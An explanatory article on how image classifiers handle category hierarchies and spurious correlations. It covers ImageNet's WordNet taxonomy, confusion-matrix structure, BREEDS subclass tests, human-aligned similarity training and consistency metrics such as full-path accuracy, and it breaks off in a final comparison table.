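# Hierarchical label consistency and spurious correlation in image classifiers

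## What do hierarchy, consistency and spurious correlation mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. The labels often belong to a taxonomy, a tree of categories in which each child is a kind of its parent. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of bird, hummingbird and green hermit, a species of hummingbird. "Bird" is a coarse label, and "green hermit" is a fine one.

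A classifier given a photograph of a green hermit at a red garden feeder might return "plant" at the coarse level and "hummingbird" at the next, which cannot both be true of one object. It might identify the bird as a bird but use the feeder to identify the species, because the training photographs of that species happened to come from gardens with feeders. It might also return "hummingbird" for a photograph of the feeder alone. The first error is visible in the labels. The second is hidden as long as the species label is right, and the third is found only when someone tests the classifier on an empty feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of feeders with no bird that four different networks labelled "hummingbird".

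### From image to label

A neural network processes an image in layers. The last layer but one produces a long list of numbers (2,048 of them in one common design), each of which responds to some visual pattern. Researchers call these numbers features. For each label $k$, the final layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

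Here $x$ is the image, $\phi_j(x)$ is the $j$-th feature, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for label $k$, and $b_k$ is the constant. The result $f_k(x)$ is the label's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one across the list:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

Because the score is a sum, any positively weighted feature raises it, whatever that feature responds to. If one of the features behind "hummingbird" responds to feeders, a feeder raises the score whether or not the picture contains a bird. The list of 1,000 labels that most research uses has no entry for bird feeders, so a photograph of an empty feeder has to get some other label. The missing label explains only part of the failure, because Neuhaus and colleagues also found photographs of bees on a feeder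 that the networks labelled "hummingbird", even though "bee" is on the list.

### ImageNet and its taxonomy

Those 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a database of photographs, and ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups nouns with the same meaning into sets called synsets and arranges the synsets by kind. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of chair, whose synset is a child of the synset for furniture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. To fill a synset, the builders sent its synonyms to image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each returned photograph showed the object.

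Most studies use only the subset of ImageNet from an annual contest that began in 2010. The organisers chose 1,000 synsets, none of which is an ancestor of another. "Hummingbird" is on the list, so "bird" cannot be. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the result as a trimmed version of the full tree. A contest category may have children in ImageNet, but the contest does not use them. The trimming is uneven. Since 2012 the list has had 120 breeds of dog but only three categories from the person branch of WordNet (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

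Each contest image has one label, even if it shows several things. A picture of a strawberry next to an apple may be labelled only "strawberry". To keep the collection varied, the organisers encouraged the workers to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects. A picture of a hummingbird at a feeder is therefore an acceptable training image for "hummingbird", but the label doesn't indicate which of the two objects it refers to.

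ImageNet does not need to store a coarse label for each image, because anyone can find it by following the WordNet tree up from the image's class. Researchers did this for *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), looking up the WordNet ancestors of every contest class and checking them against 55 broad concepts such as plant, tool and vehicle.

Training, however, usually ignores the tree. The standard penalty for each training image, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the image shows a husky and the network gives "husky" 0.60, "malamute" 0.39 and "lorry" 0.01, the penalty is $-\ln 0.60$, about 0.51. Swapping the last two numbers would make "lorry" the network's second choice but leave the penalty at 0.51. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that the usual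 set-up takes no account of how classes are related. The trained network may still reflect those relations, since malamutes look like huskies and lorries don't.

The contest's scoring originally included a "hierarchical error", which used the tree to set the penalty for each mistake. The penalty was the height of the lowest ancestor that the predicted and true classes share. Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore drew a smaller penalty than mistaking a dog for a container ship, because the two breeds share an ancestor much lower in the tree. Later work uses the same idea under the name LCA (lowest common ancestor) distance. The organisers dropped the measure from 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as simpler ones, which is a reasonable ground for a contest but a weaker one for research. Bertinetto and colleagues argued for reviving such measures because the number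 of mistakes had fallen greatly over the years while their severity had barely changed.

### AlexNet and SAM

AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, won the 2012 contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across the image, and AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Entrants could give five guesses per image, and AlexNet's five missed the correct label for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many accounts quote 15.3%, the result of a larger ensemble with two members that had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks.

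Later studies often return to AlexNet, partly because a comparison that starts with it spans the whole period of deep learning on one dataset. The original paper reported its results only as plain error rates, without taking the taxonomy into account, and Bertinetto and colleagues trace the later neglect of hierarchical measures to that precedent. With only eight layers, AlexNet is also practical to retrain with one thing changed. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) did this in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* to test what happens when training includes the hierarchy.

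*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which takes a prompt such as a click or a box and outlines the object there. The original model does not label the object. The annotators who helped to make its training data worked on things they could name, but Meta, which developed the model, did not collect the names. Its successor, SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match, so the user still supplies the name.

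### Two kinds of consistency

A classifier's labels for an image are semantically consistent when they lie on one path of the taxonomy, as "bird", "hummingbird" and "green hermit" do. Park and colleagues give "plant" and "hummingbird" as an example of a violation.

A classifier that predicts only the finest label and looks up its ancestors cannot be inconsistent in this sense. The requirement matters only when a model chooses a label at each level separately, for example with one output layer per level. A good reason to build models that way is that a bird can be too far away for anyone to identify its species but still be recognizable as a bird. A classifier that predicts only species has to guess one.

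A single coherent set of probabilities can also produce inconsistent labels. If a classifier gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.40, "rose" 0.35 and "daisy" 0.25, the most probable fine label is "hummingbird". The probability of a coarse class is the sum of the probabilities of the fine classes below it, so "plant" has 0.60 and "bird" 0.40, and the most probable coarse label is "plant". A clash between levels may therefore reflect divided evidence, and does not by itself show that the model used different parts of the image for the two labels.

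Consistent labels can still be wrong. If the classifier labels the hummingbird photograph "plant", "flower" and "rose", the three labels agree but all are wrong. This error does not raise the inconsistency rate, which is the share of images whose labels do not form a path. It does lower full-path accuracy, which Park and colleagues propose and treat as their main measure, because that is the share of images with the correct label at every level.

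Coarse and fine predictions are visually consistent when they draw on the same object or region of the image, though not necessarily the same pixels. Park and colleagues argue that the fine label "green hermit" should depend on details such as the beak, wings and tail, and the coarse label "bird" on the larger region that those details make up. A classifier that gets "bird" from the bird and "green hermit" from the feeder is visually inconsistent, even if both labels are correct. But using the same region for both labels doesn't guarantee that the region is the right one. A classifier could get both "bird" and "hummingbird" from the feeder, and its predictions would be consistent in names and in region even though it made no use of the bird.

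### Core features and spurious correlations

That last classifier does not rely on core features, which are visual properties of the object the label names, such as the hummingbird's long beak. The feeder is not a core feature because it is part of the surroundings. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and a non-core feature that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere.

Neuhaus and colleagues define spurious features using sets. Let $C_k$ be all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ all images that contain some feature $s$, say a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when some images contain both and others contain the feature without the object. It becomes spurious when a classifier picks it up as a feature of the class. It is harmful when it alone is enough to make the classifier assign the label to an image with no such object. The formal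 condition for correlation is very loose, since one image of a feeder with a hummingbird and one without would meet it, but they add in words that the feature and object must occur together frequently. Correlation depends only on the images, while spuriousness in their sense also depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same pictures may differ in it.

They also grant that context has legitimate uses. People rely on it too, and a blurred shape beside a feeder is more likely to be a hummingbird than one beside a motorway. Context becomes a problem when a classifier gives it more weight than the object or uses it instead of the object.

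In ImageNet, 15% of the training images for "hummingbird" show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Hummingbird feeders appear in no other class, so within the training set a feeder is a reliable sign of a hummingbird. The contest's test photographs came from the same procedure of searching and voting, so using the feeder doesn't lower a network's test accuracy and may raise it.

A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation does worse when the photographs change. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model meets and those it trained on. Images that resemble the reference dataset are in-distribution, and the others are out-of-distribution. Neuhaus and colleagues cite two cases from earlier work. One classifier failed to recognise a cow on a beach, where the usual grass was missing. A pneumonia detector did badly at new hospitals because it had learned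 to identify the hospital that an image came from.

High accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on spurious features. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a standard network correctly labelled 98.3% of the training images of the house finch, a small songbird. Human annotators judged one of the features behind that label to be core and another to be spurious. Adding noise to the part of the image tied to the spurious feature lowered accuracy by 24.6 percentage points, while noise of about the same overall size on the part tied to the core feature lowered it by 60 points. The network therefore depended mainly on the bird, but also considerably on something else.

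This result covers only one class, and adding noise is a crude test. Neuhaus and colleagues object that experiments of this type found no significant difference overall between disturbing core and spurious features, and that they leave open whether the spurious feature alone would trigger the label. They therefore looked for photographs of feeders without birds. They ranked nine million web photographs by how strongly each activated the part of a network that responds to feeders, looked through the top of the ranking, and kept images that showed no hummingbird but that all four of their networks labelled as one. That left 77 images, many of them of red flowers because the collection held few feeders, so they added feeder photographs from Flickr. The set shows that the failure occurs in real images, but not how often, because they kept only photographs on which the networks failed.

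## Do classifiers learn category structure they were not taught?

Standard training on the 1,000 ImageNet labels does not use the taxonomy. If a network groups huskies with malamutes, the grouping must come from the photographs. Researchers have looked for such groupings in networks' mistakes, in their internal features, and in how well they label kinds of animals and objects that were not in the training data. The results differ, partly because "learning the hierarchy" means something different in each test.

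### Blocks in the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell holds the number of images from the row's class that the network gave the column's label, so all the mistakes are off the diagonal. With 1,000 classes the matrix has a million cells, and whether a pattern is visible depends on the order of the classes. Alsallakh and colleagues reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes next to each other. Classes that a network often confuses then form dense square blocks along the diagonal. Repeating the procedure inside each block gives smaller blocks, and the nested blocks amount to a tree of categories derived only from the network's mistakes.

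They applied this to publicly available convolutional networks, using the contest's 50,000 labelled validation photographs. Two large blocks appeared consistently and together held more than 98% of the misclassifications. One contained natural objects, such as plants and animals, and the other artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. Smaller blocks inside each held most of its confusions. They found the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet instead.

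Some of those mistakes would land in the two blocks by chance. If one block contains a share $q$ of the classes and errors spread evenly over all wrong labels, the share that stays within a block is about

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The chance share is 50% for two equal blocks, 52% for a 60/40 split and 58% for a 70/30 split. Alsallakh and colleagues do not give the sizes of their blocks, but for any of these splits, mistakes that crossed the boundary were less than a twentieth as common as they would be if mistakes were spread evenly. Reordering the classes to reveal blocks will put slightly more than the chance share inside them even when errors are random. That cannot explain this result, because the same blocks appear in WordNet's order, which is based on word meanings.

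Comparing the networks' errors with evenly spread ones is a weak test, though. Animals and vehicles look different, so a network that compared only shapes and colours would also rarely confuse them. Where visual similarity and taxonomy conflict, the errors tend to follow visual similarity. For example, WordNet puts "fruit" and "edible fruit" in different branches, and the networks often confused classes in one with classes in the other. Some classes also overlap in meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "mushroom" and "bolete" (a type of mushroom), and no network could be expected to keep such pairs apart. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that problems of this sort affect about 5% of the classes.

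### Broad groups come first

The broad groups also appeared early in training. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet from scratch, the major blocks were visible after one epoch (one pass through the training images), and subgroups emerged in the second. By the end, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. Features in the early layers had largely settled after two epochs, while those in the deeper layers kept changing.

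The researchers trained a separate linear classifier, like the network's own final layer, on each layer's output to find out what that layer could distinguish. They counted how often the classifier put an image in the right group, even if it got the exact class wrong. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, but narrower groups needed the deeper layers. In GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, an early layer had no features specific to wheeled vehicles, but a later layer had several.

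The features that distinguished whole groups often responded to shape, pose or background. Background mattered for fishes and geological formations. Some features responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, because the two groups share aspects of pose. No single feature distinguished "devices" from everything else. A network can therefore group fish together, as the taxonomy does, partly because they appear in water.

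### AlexNet with the hierarchy added

Alsallakh and colleagues used these findings to build a version of AlexNet whose training included the hierarchy. They attached side branches to the convolutional layers, each of which sorted images into groups. The branch on the first layer had three broad groups, and later branches had more. For each layer, they chose the groups that its features already separated best. The training penalty counted errors in both the groups and the final label. After training, they removed the branches, which left a network with the same complexity as the ordinary AlexNet.

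The share of validation images with a wrong first guess fell from 42.6% with the ordinary AlexNet to 34.33% with the new version. The top-five error, which is the share of images with the correct label missing from the top five guesses, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. The ordinary AlexNet here does worse than the contest entry, which combined several networks. The new version also learned quickly, reaching a top-five error of 24.6% after four epochs.

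Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the hierarchy because the final network is no larger than the original. That rules out extra capacity at test time as the cause, but the branches also changed how the network trained. Training adjusts each layer using the gradient, an error signal that travels backwards from the output and can fade before it reaches the early layers. A branch on an early layer delivers an error signal there directly, whatever the branch is trained to predict. Alsallakh and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their design.

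The branches clearly helped, but it is unknown how much of the 8-point gain came from the taxonomy. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to train the same network with branches that predict random groups of classes, or all 1,000 labels.

### New members of a familiar category

A classifier that has learned what bears look like should recognise a species of bear it has never seen. Mistakes among known classes can't show whether it would, so *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests networks on unseen subclasses. It trains them on some subclasses of each superclass, using only superclass labels such as "bear", and then tests them on other subclasses of the same superclasses. In one of the tests, the networks train on sloth bears and American black bears and are tested on polar bears and brown bears.

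WordNet needed changes for this purpose because it groups categories by meaning rather than appearance. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", for example, but look little alike. Categories at the same depth can also differ greatly in how specific they are; the "dog" branch is 25 times the size of the "cat" branch. Some categories have more than one parent. Santurkar and colleagues edited the tree by hand, removing abstract categories and moving others so that each level held categories of similar breadth. They built four tasks from the edited tree, each named after its part of the tree and its number of superclasses, and split the subclasses at random between training and testing.

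The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The column for known subclasses shows accuracy on new photographs of the subclasses that appeared in training. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | Known subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses after retraining the last layer | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
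| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points on the new subclasses. It stayed far above chance, which is under 8% on every task, so the networks had learned something that carried over. Networks that were more accurate on the known subclasses generally kept a larger fraction of that accuracy on the new ones. AlexNet was the baseline for that comparison, but Santurkar and colleagues plot its results without giving the figures.

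For the retraining test, Santurkar and colleagues kept every layer but the last and fitted a new last layer to labelled photographs of the new subclasses. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the features were often good enough but the original last layer had combined them in a way that suited only the known subclasses. The retrained networks were still less accurate than networks trained entirely on the new subclasses. Their reported accuracy is also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) by its accuracy on the test images.

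Accuracy fell least when Santurkar and colleagues chose closely related subclasses for training and testing, and most when they chose distantly related ones. Retraining the last layer brought accuracy to a similar level for all of these choices. Training methods meant to make networks more robust, such as blanking out random patches of each image, raised the fraction of accuracy that networks kept on the new subclasses by at most a few percentage points.

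People handled new subclasses much better than the networks did. Annotators saw example photographs from two unnamed superclasses and assigned new photographs to one or the other. Their accuracy dropped only slightly for new subclasses, and on two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on known subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

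Hiding the category names was meant to stop people from using what they already knew, but anyone who sees twenty bears will work out that the group is "bear". The annotators could therefore draw on a lifetime of seeing bears, while the networks had only the training photographs. The comparison shows that the task is possible, but it is weaker evidence that people learn categories better than networks do from the same examples.

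The drop could also have more than one cause. Polar bears differ from black bears in colour and usually appear against snow or ice. A network that used woodland as a sign of "bear" would fail on them for the same reason the classifier mentioned earlier failed on a cow at the beach. The BREEDS scores alone don't show whether a network failed in this way or didn't learn what bears have in common.

### Similarity inside the network

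A more direct approach is to compare the features that a network produces for different images. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this with an odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their feature lists, which means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results:

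$$S_{ij} = \sum_m x_{im}\,x_{jm}$$

Given three images, the network's choice is the one outside the most similar pair. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

The Levels dataset contains judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with the majority. The bottom row of the table gives the human equivalent, which is how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

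| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| One participant | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-L, a large vision transformer, were all trained on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 is also a vision transformer, but it was trained on images without labels. ViT-L had the highest class-boundary score but was close to guessing on coarse triplets. Two smaller versions of ViT-L did slightly better on the coarse triplets, scoring 40.1% and 36.1%. Training on class labels can evidently produce features that separate classes very well but barely reflect which classes people find alike.

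A model can get a low coarse score for reasons other than ignorance of the taxonomy. The instructions let participants judge by meaning or by appearance, and three unrelated objects may have no right answer. People agreed on these triplets only about 62% of the time. But the features also conflicted with biology. In ViT-B, the middle-sized version, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

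Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to add the missing structure with a three-stage method called AligNet. They started from THINGS, a separate collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects.

- A "teacher" network learns to imitate people. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which originally trained on images paired with text. Its own layers stay fixed, and a linear transformation of its features, $x' = Wx + b$, is fitted to the human judgements. The fit uses estimated probabilities for each choice, so that it reflects how divided people are. This raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the estimated ceiling is 66.7%.
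- The teacher judges new triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet training images into clusters by their transformed features, then drew ten million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
- A "student" network, such as ViT-B, trains to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

In the last stage, softmax turns each network's three similarities into the probabilities that each pair is the closest. Dividing the similarities by a constant $\tau$ beforehand sets how strongly a difference between them affects the probabilities. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

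$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p^{\text{teacher}}}{p^{\text{student}}}$$

A second penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their starting values, so that it doesn't lose what it already knew.

After this training, every student scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse triplets, above the 61.9% for individual people. A network can score higher than individuals because, once it has learned the typical answer, it can match the majority more often than any one person does. Images from the same category moved closer together, while images from different broad categories moved apart, and lizards became similar to other animals.

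Muttenthaler and colleagues ran two comparisons that help show how much of this came from the human judgements. In one, they trained the student to copy the original teacher, without the human judgements. In the other, they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS judgements. The coarse scores were as follows.

| | Original | Linear transformation only | Copying the original teacher | Full method |
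|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

For the two networks trained on ImageNet labels, almost two-thirds of the gain came from copying a stronger network, and the rest came from the human judgements. For DINOv2, copying the original teacher lowered the score, so the human judgements were essential. The linear transformation alone was nearly enough for DINOv2 and SigLIP, because their features already held most of the information people use to judge broad similarity, though other information outweighed it. The transformation did little for ViT-B and ViT-L. Either their features lacked this information, or the transformation, which a penalty keeps simple, could not extract it.

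AligNet also helped with ordinary classification. When the networks learned new classes from one labelled example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. All the networks also improved on the four BREEDS tasks, but this is weaker evidence because the student networks had trained on triplets from the whole ImageNet training set, which includes the "new" subclasses. The teacher's judgements indicated which of those images were alike, and ViT-B had also trained on the subclasses with their labels. In the original BREEDS experiments, the networks had not trained on those subclasses at all.

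The weakness at the coarse level may not extend to newer systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 text-and-image model, answered the coarse triplets in words and agreed with the majority on 61.3% of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this weak compared with AligNet's scores, but one person agrees with the others about as often.

### Adding up the probabilities

A classifier's probabilities contain information that its top prediction leaves out. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to compare a network with a taxonomy. They sum the probabilities at each level of the taxonomy, so "flower" receives the total for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

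Suppose a network gives a photograph of a rose 0.50 for "rose", 0.45 for "tulip" and 0.05 for "lorry". It is unsure about the species, but "flower" gets 0.95. If the 0.45 had gone to "apple" instead, "flower" would get only 0.50, and much of the doubt would remain at the higher level. *Abstraction match* measures how much confusion disappears at the next level up. *Concept co-confusion* measures how often a network confuses a given pair of categories, whether broad or narrow. *Subgraph preference* indicates which parts of the taxonomy the network favours, for instance specific categories over general ones.

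In one case, Boggust and colleagues examined a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, each belonging to a broader category. Most of the classifier's mistakes did not fit this taxonomy. It had learned to tell images apart by visual properties such as colour, while the taxonomy groups things by biology and use. The researchers acknowledge that the taxonomy may sometimes need changing rather than the classifier, and that a mismatch may point to a better way of grouping the classes.

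This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 98% that Alsallakh and colleagues found, because the two results concern different levels of the category hierarchy, as well as different networks and images. A network that mistakes a red apple for a rose confuses fruit with flowers, but both are natural objects. It could make this type of mistake constantly and still show two clean blocks in its confusion matrix.

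The method assumes that a network's uncertainty reflects the categories it has learned. That is reasonable when the network is uncertain about an image, but when it gives one label a probability of 0.99, its output shows little about how it relates the other labels.

### Why the tests disagree

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose, for example, that a network has three features, which respond to feathers, gardens and water. A hummingbird in a garden scores (1, 5, 0), a duck on a pond scores (1, 0, 5), and a watering can in a garden scores (0, 5, 0). The dot product of the hummingbird and the watering can is 25, while that of the hummingbird and the duck is 1. In the odd-one-out task, most people would pick the watering can, but this network would pick the duck because the feather feature has little influence on overall similarity. A linear classifier could still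 separate the birds from the can using only that feature.

AlexNet may have learned some category structure it was not taught. Its confusion matrix has the expected blocks, and linear classifiers can separate broad groups using features from its early layers. However, its features agreed with people on only 38.4% of the coarse triplets.

The same example shows what could happen in a BREEDS test. If all the birds in training are garden birds and none of the other objects come from gardens, the last layer can identify "bird" from the garden feature and will then miss the duck. Retraining that layer on pond birds would restore its accuracy, but it could do so by giving weight to either feathers or water. The recovery in the retraining experiments therefore shows that the features can separate the new subclasses, but not whether they do so with anything that all members of the category share.

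Each result supports a different claim. Blocks in a confusion matrix mean that wrong labels are usually related to the right ones, which LCA distance measures for each mistake, but they give no information about the images a network labels correctly. A successful linear classifier means that someone who already knows the categories can find them in the features. A high odd-one-out score means that the shared category outweighs everything else the images have in common, but a classifier can label the images correctly without this.

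BREEDS comes closest to testing what we ordinarily mean by knowing what a bear is, because the network has to apply the category to kinds of bear it has never seen. But those networks trained on the label "bear", so even a perfect score would not show that a network can learn the category without being taught it. The networks with 1,000 labels were not taught the category, but they cannot take the same test because they have no output for "bear".

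## How often do a classifier's coarse and fine labels contradict each other?

In one comparison of six models that choose their coarse and fine labels separately, the two labels contradicted each other on 3% to 17% of images. The rate depends partly on the model's accuracy and partly on the source of its coarse labels.

### Where the coarse label comes from

The most direct design uses a separate classifier for each level. One network learns to tell birds from plants, and another learns to tell hummingbirds from ducks and roses. The two share only their training photographs, so nothing keeps their labels compatible. Each extra level also means another network to train and store.

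Other models use one network with an output layer, or head, for each level, and the heads share most of the network's features. In FGN, the features behind the fine label also feed the coarse head, while HRN adds coarse features to the fine ones. TransHP, a vision transformer, inserts learned signals for the coarse classes partway through the network to guide the fine label. Parag and Wang (2020), in *Multilayer Dense Connections for Hierarchical Concept Prediction*, give each broad category a score between zero and one and multiply the values for everything below it by that score. A low score for "bird" therefore weakens the signal for "hummingbird". This encourages agreement but doesn't guarantee it, because the network still picks its fine label by the highest softmax probability and its broad categories by a threshold.

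A classifier with only fine outputs can also supply coarse labels. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) calculates coarse accuracy by looking up the parent of the top fine label. Another method is to add up the probabilities of each parent's children, as *United We Learn Better* (2021) does, and choose the parent with the highest total. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) uses these sums to test classifiers on 70 aircraft families. A training penalty that took the taxonomy into account matched or beat the standard one in 59 of the families, with a mean gain of 7.21%, so coarse labels can improve without a coarse head.

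A classifier's coarse and fine labels always agree if we get the coarse label by looking up the fine label's parent. They can contradict each other if we instead add up the fine-label probabilities under each parent and pick the parent with the highest total, as in the earlier example where "hummingbird" was the most likely fine label but "plant" had the higher total.

### Four measures and ten photographs

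Park and colleagues use four measures, which also appear in *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025):

- Level accuracy is the share of images with the correct label at one level.
- Weighted average precision combines the level accuracies, giving more weight to levels with more classes. If level $l$ has $N_l$ classes and accuracy $P_l$, it is $\sum_l \frac{N_l}{\sum_k N_k} P_l$.
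- The inconsistency rate, as before, is the share of images whose labels do not form a path.
- Full-path accuracy is the share with the correct label at every level.

Suppose a model labels ten photographs of hummingbirds as follows.

| Photographs | Coarse label | Fine label | Valid path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | bird | hummingbird | yes |
| 1 | plant | rose | yes |
| 2 | bird | rose | no |
| 1 | plant | hummingbird | no |

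Coarse accuracy is 80%, because eight of the ten photographs have the label "bird". Fine accuracy is 70%, full-path accuracy is 60%, and the inconsistency rate is 30%. If the taxonomy had twice as many fine classes as coarse ones, weighted average precision would be one-third of 80% plus two-thirds of 70%, or 73.3%.

Full-path accuracy depends on whether the coarse and fine errors fall on the same photographs, so it can't be calculated from the accuracy at each level alone. If one level is 80% accurate and the other 70%, full-path accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Weighted average precision doesn't reflect this overlap either, because it uses only the level accuracies.

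The inconsistency rate can improve while a model gets worse, because it doesn't count labels that agree but are wrong. When Park and colleagues trained their model, H-CAST, without one of its two training penalties, its inconsistency rate on one benchmark fell from 3.19% to 1.71%, but so did its full-path accuracy, from 85.12% to 84.00%. Park and colleagues rely mainly on full-path accuracy, as does *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025).

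### Results on Living-17

That benchmark was Living-17, one of the four BREEDS tasks. Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same 34 subclasses, two for each of the 17 superclasses, so the test measures performance on 1,700 new photographs of subclasses seen in training.

The table includes a set of separate ordinary vision transformers (ViTs) and a set of separate CAST networks, which are transformers that group an image into segments as they process it. H-CAST adds labels at several levels to CAST and is meant to tie them to the same part of the image.

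| | Coarse accuracy | Fine accuracy | Full-path accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ViTs | 75.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 17.1% |
| Separate CAST networks | 88.1% | 82.9% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| FGN | 72.6% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 12.1% |
| HRN | 87.5% | 81.5% | 79.2% | 6.3% |
| TransHP | 83.0% | 76.7% | 74.4% | 8.4% |
| H-CAST | 90.8% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 3.2% |

H-CAST did best on every measure. The separate ViTs produced contradictory labels most often, but FGN had the lowest full-path accuracy because it made more mistakes at each level.

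Replacing the separate ViTs with separate CAST networks roughly halved the inconsistency rate, even though the coarse and fine levels were still not connected. More accurate classifiers produce fewer contradictory labels, since two correct labels cannot contradict each other. A lower inconsistency rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned how the levels are related.

The Living-17 figures are consistent with one another, but some of the published results for the other BREEDS tasks cannot be right. On Non-living-26, for example, one model has a full-path accuracy of 72.04% and a fine accuracy of 68.39%. Full-path accuracy cannot exceed fine accuracy, because an image counts toward full-path accuracy only if the model predicts its fine label correctly.

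### Looking up the parent instead

The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of discarding the coarse network and looking up the parent of each fine label. The inconsistency rate is then zero, and full-path accuracy equals fine accuracy, because a correct fine label always has a correct parent. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), which calls full-path accuracy "hierarchical consistent accuracy", notes that this measure cannot exceed fine accuracy.

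The separate CAST networks would then score 82.9% rather than 78.8% in full-path accuracy, which would cut H-CAST's lead from 6.3 points to 2.2. H-CAST would also no longer be smaller. Park and colleagues list 78.5 million parameters for the separate CAST networks and 26.2 million for H-CAST, but the fine CAST network alone has about 26 million.

A 2.2-point lead amounts to 38 of the 1,700 photographs. If the two scores came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points. Testing both models on the same photographs usually makes the comparison more precise, but Park and colleagues give only one result per model, so the comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs.

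Their other benchmarks provide stronger evidence of this. FGVC-Aircraft has 100 aircraft models, CUB-200-2011 has 200 bird species, and iNaturalist 2021-Mini has 10,000 species of all kinds. Each has three levels of labels. The table compares H-CAST with separate CAST networks where Park and colleagues tested them, and with TransHP on iNaturalist. The "parent lookup" columns are the models' fine accuracies.

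| | Rival | Rival, full-path accuracy | Rival, parent lookup | H-CAST, full-path accuracy | H-CAST, parent lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Separate CAST | 78.8% | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
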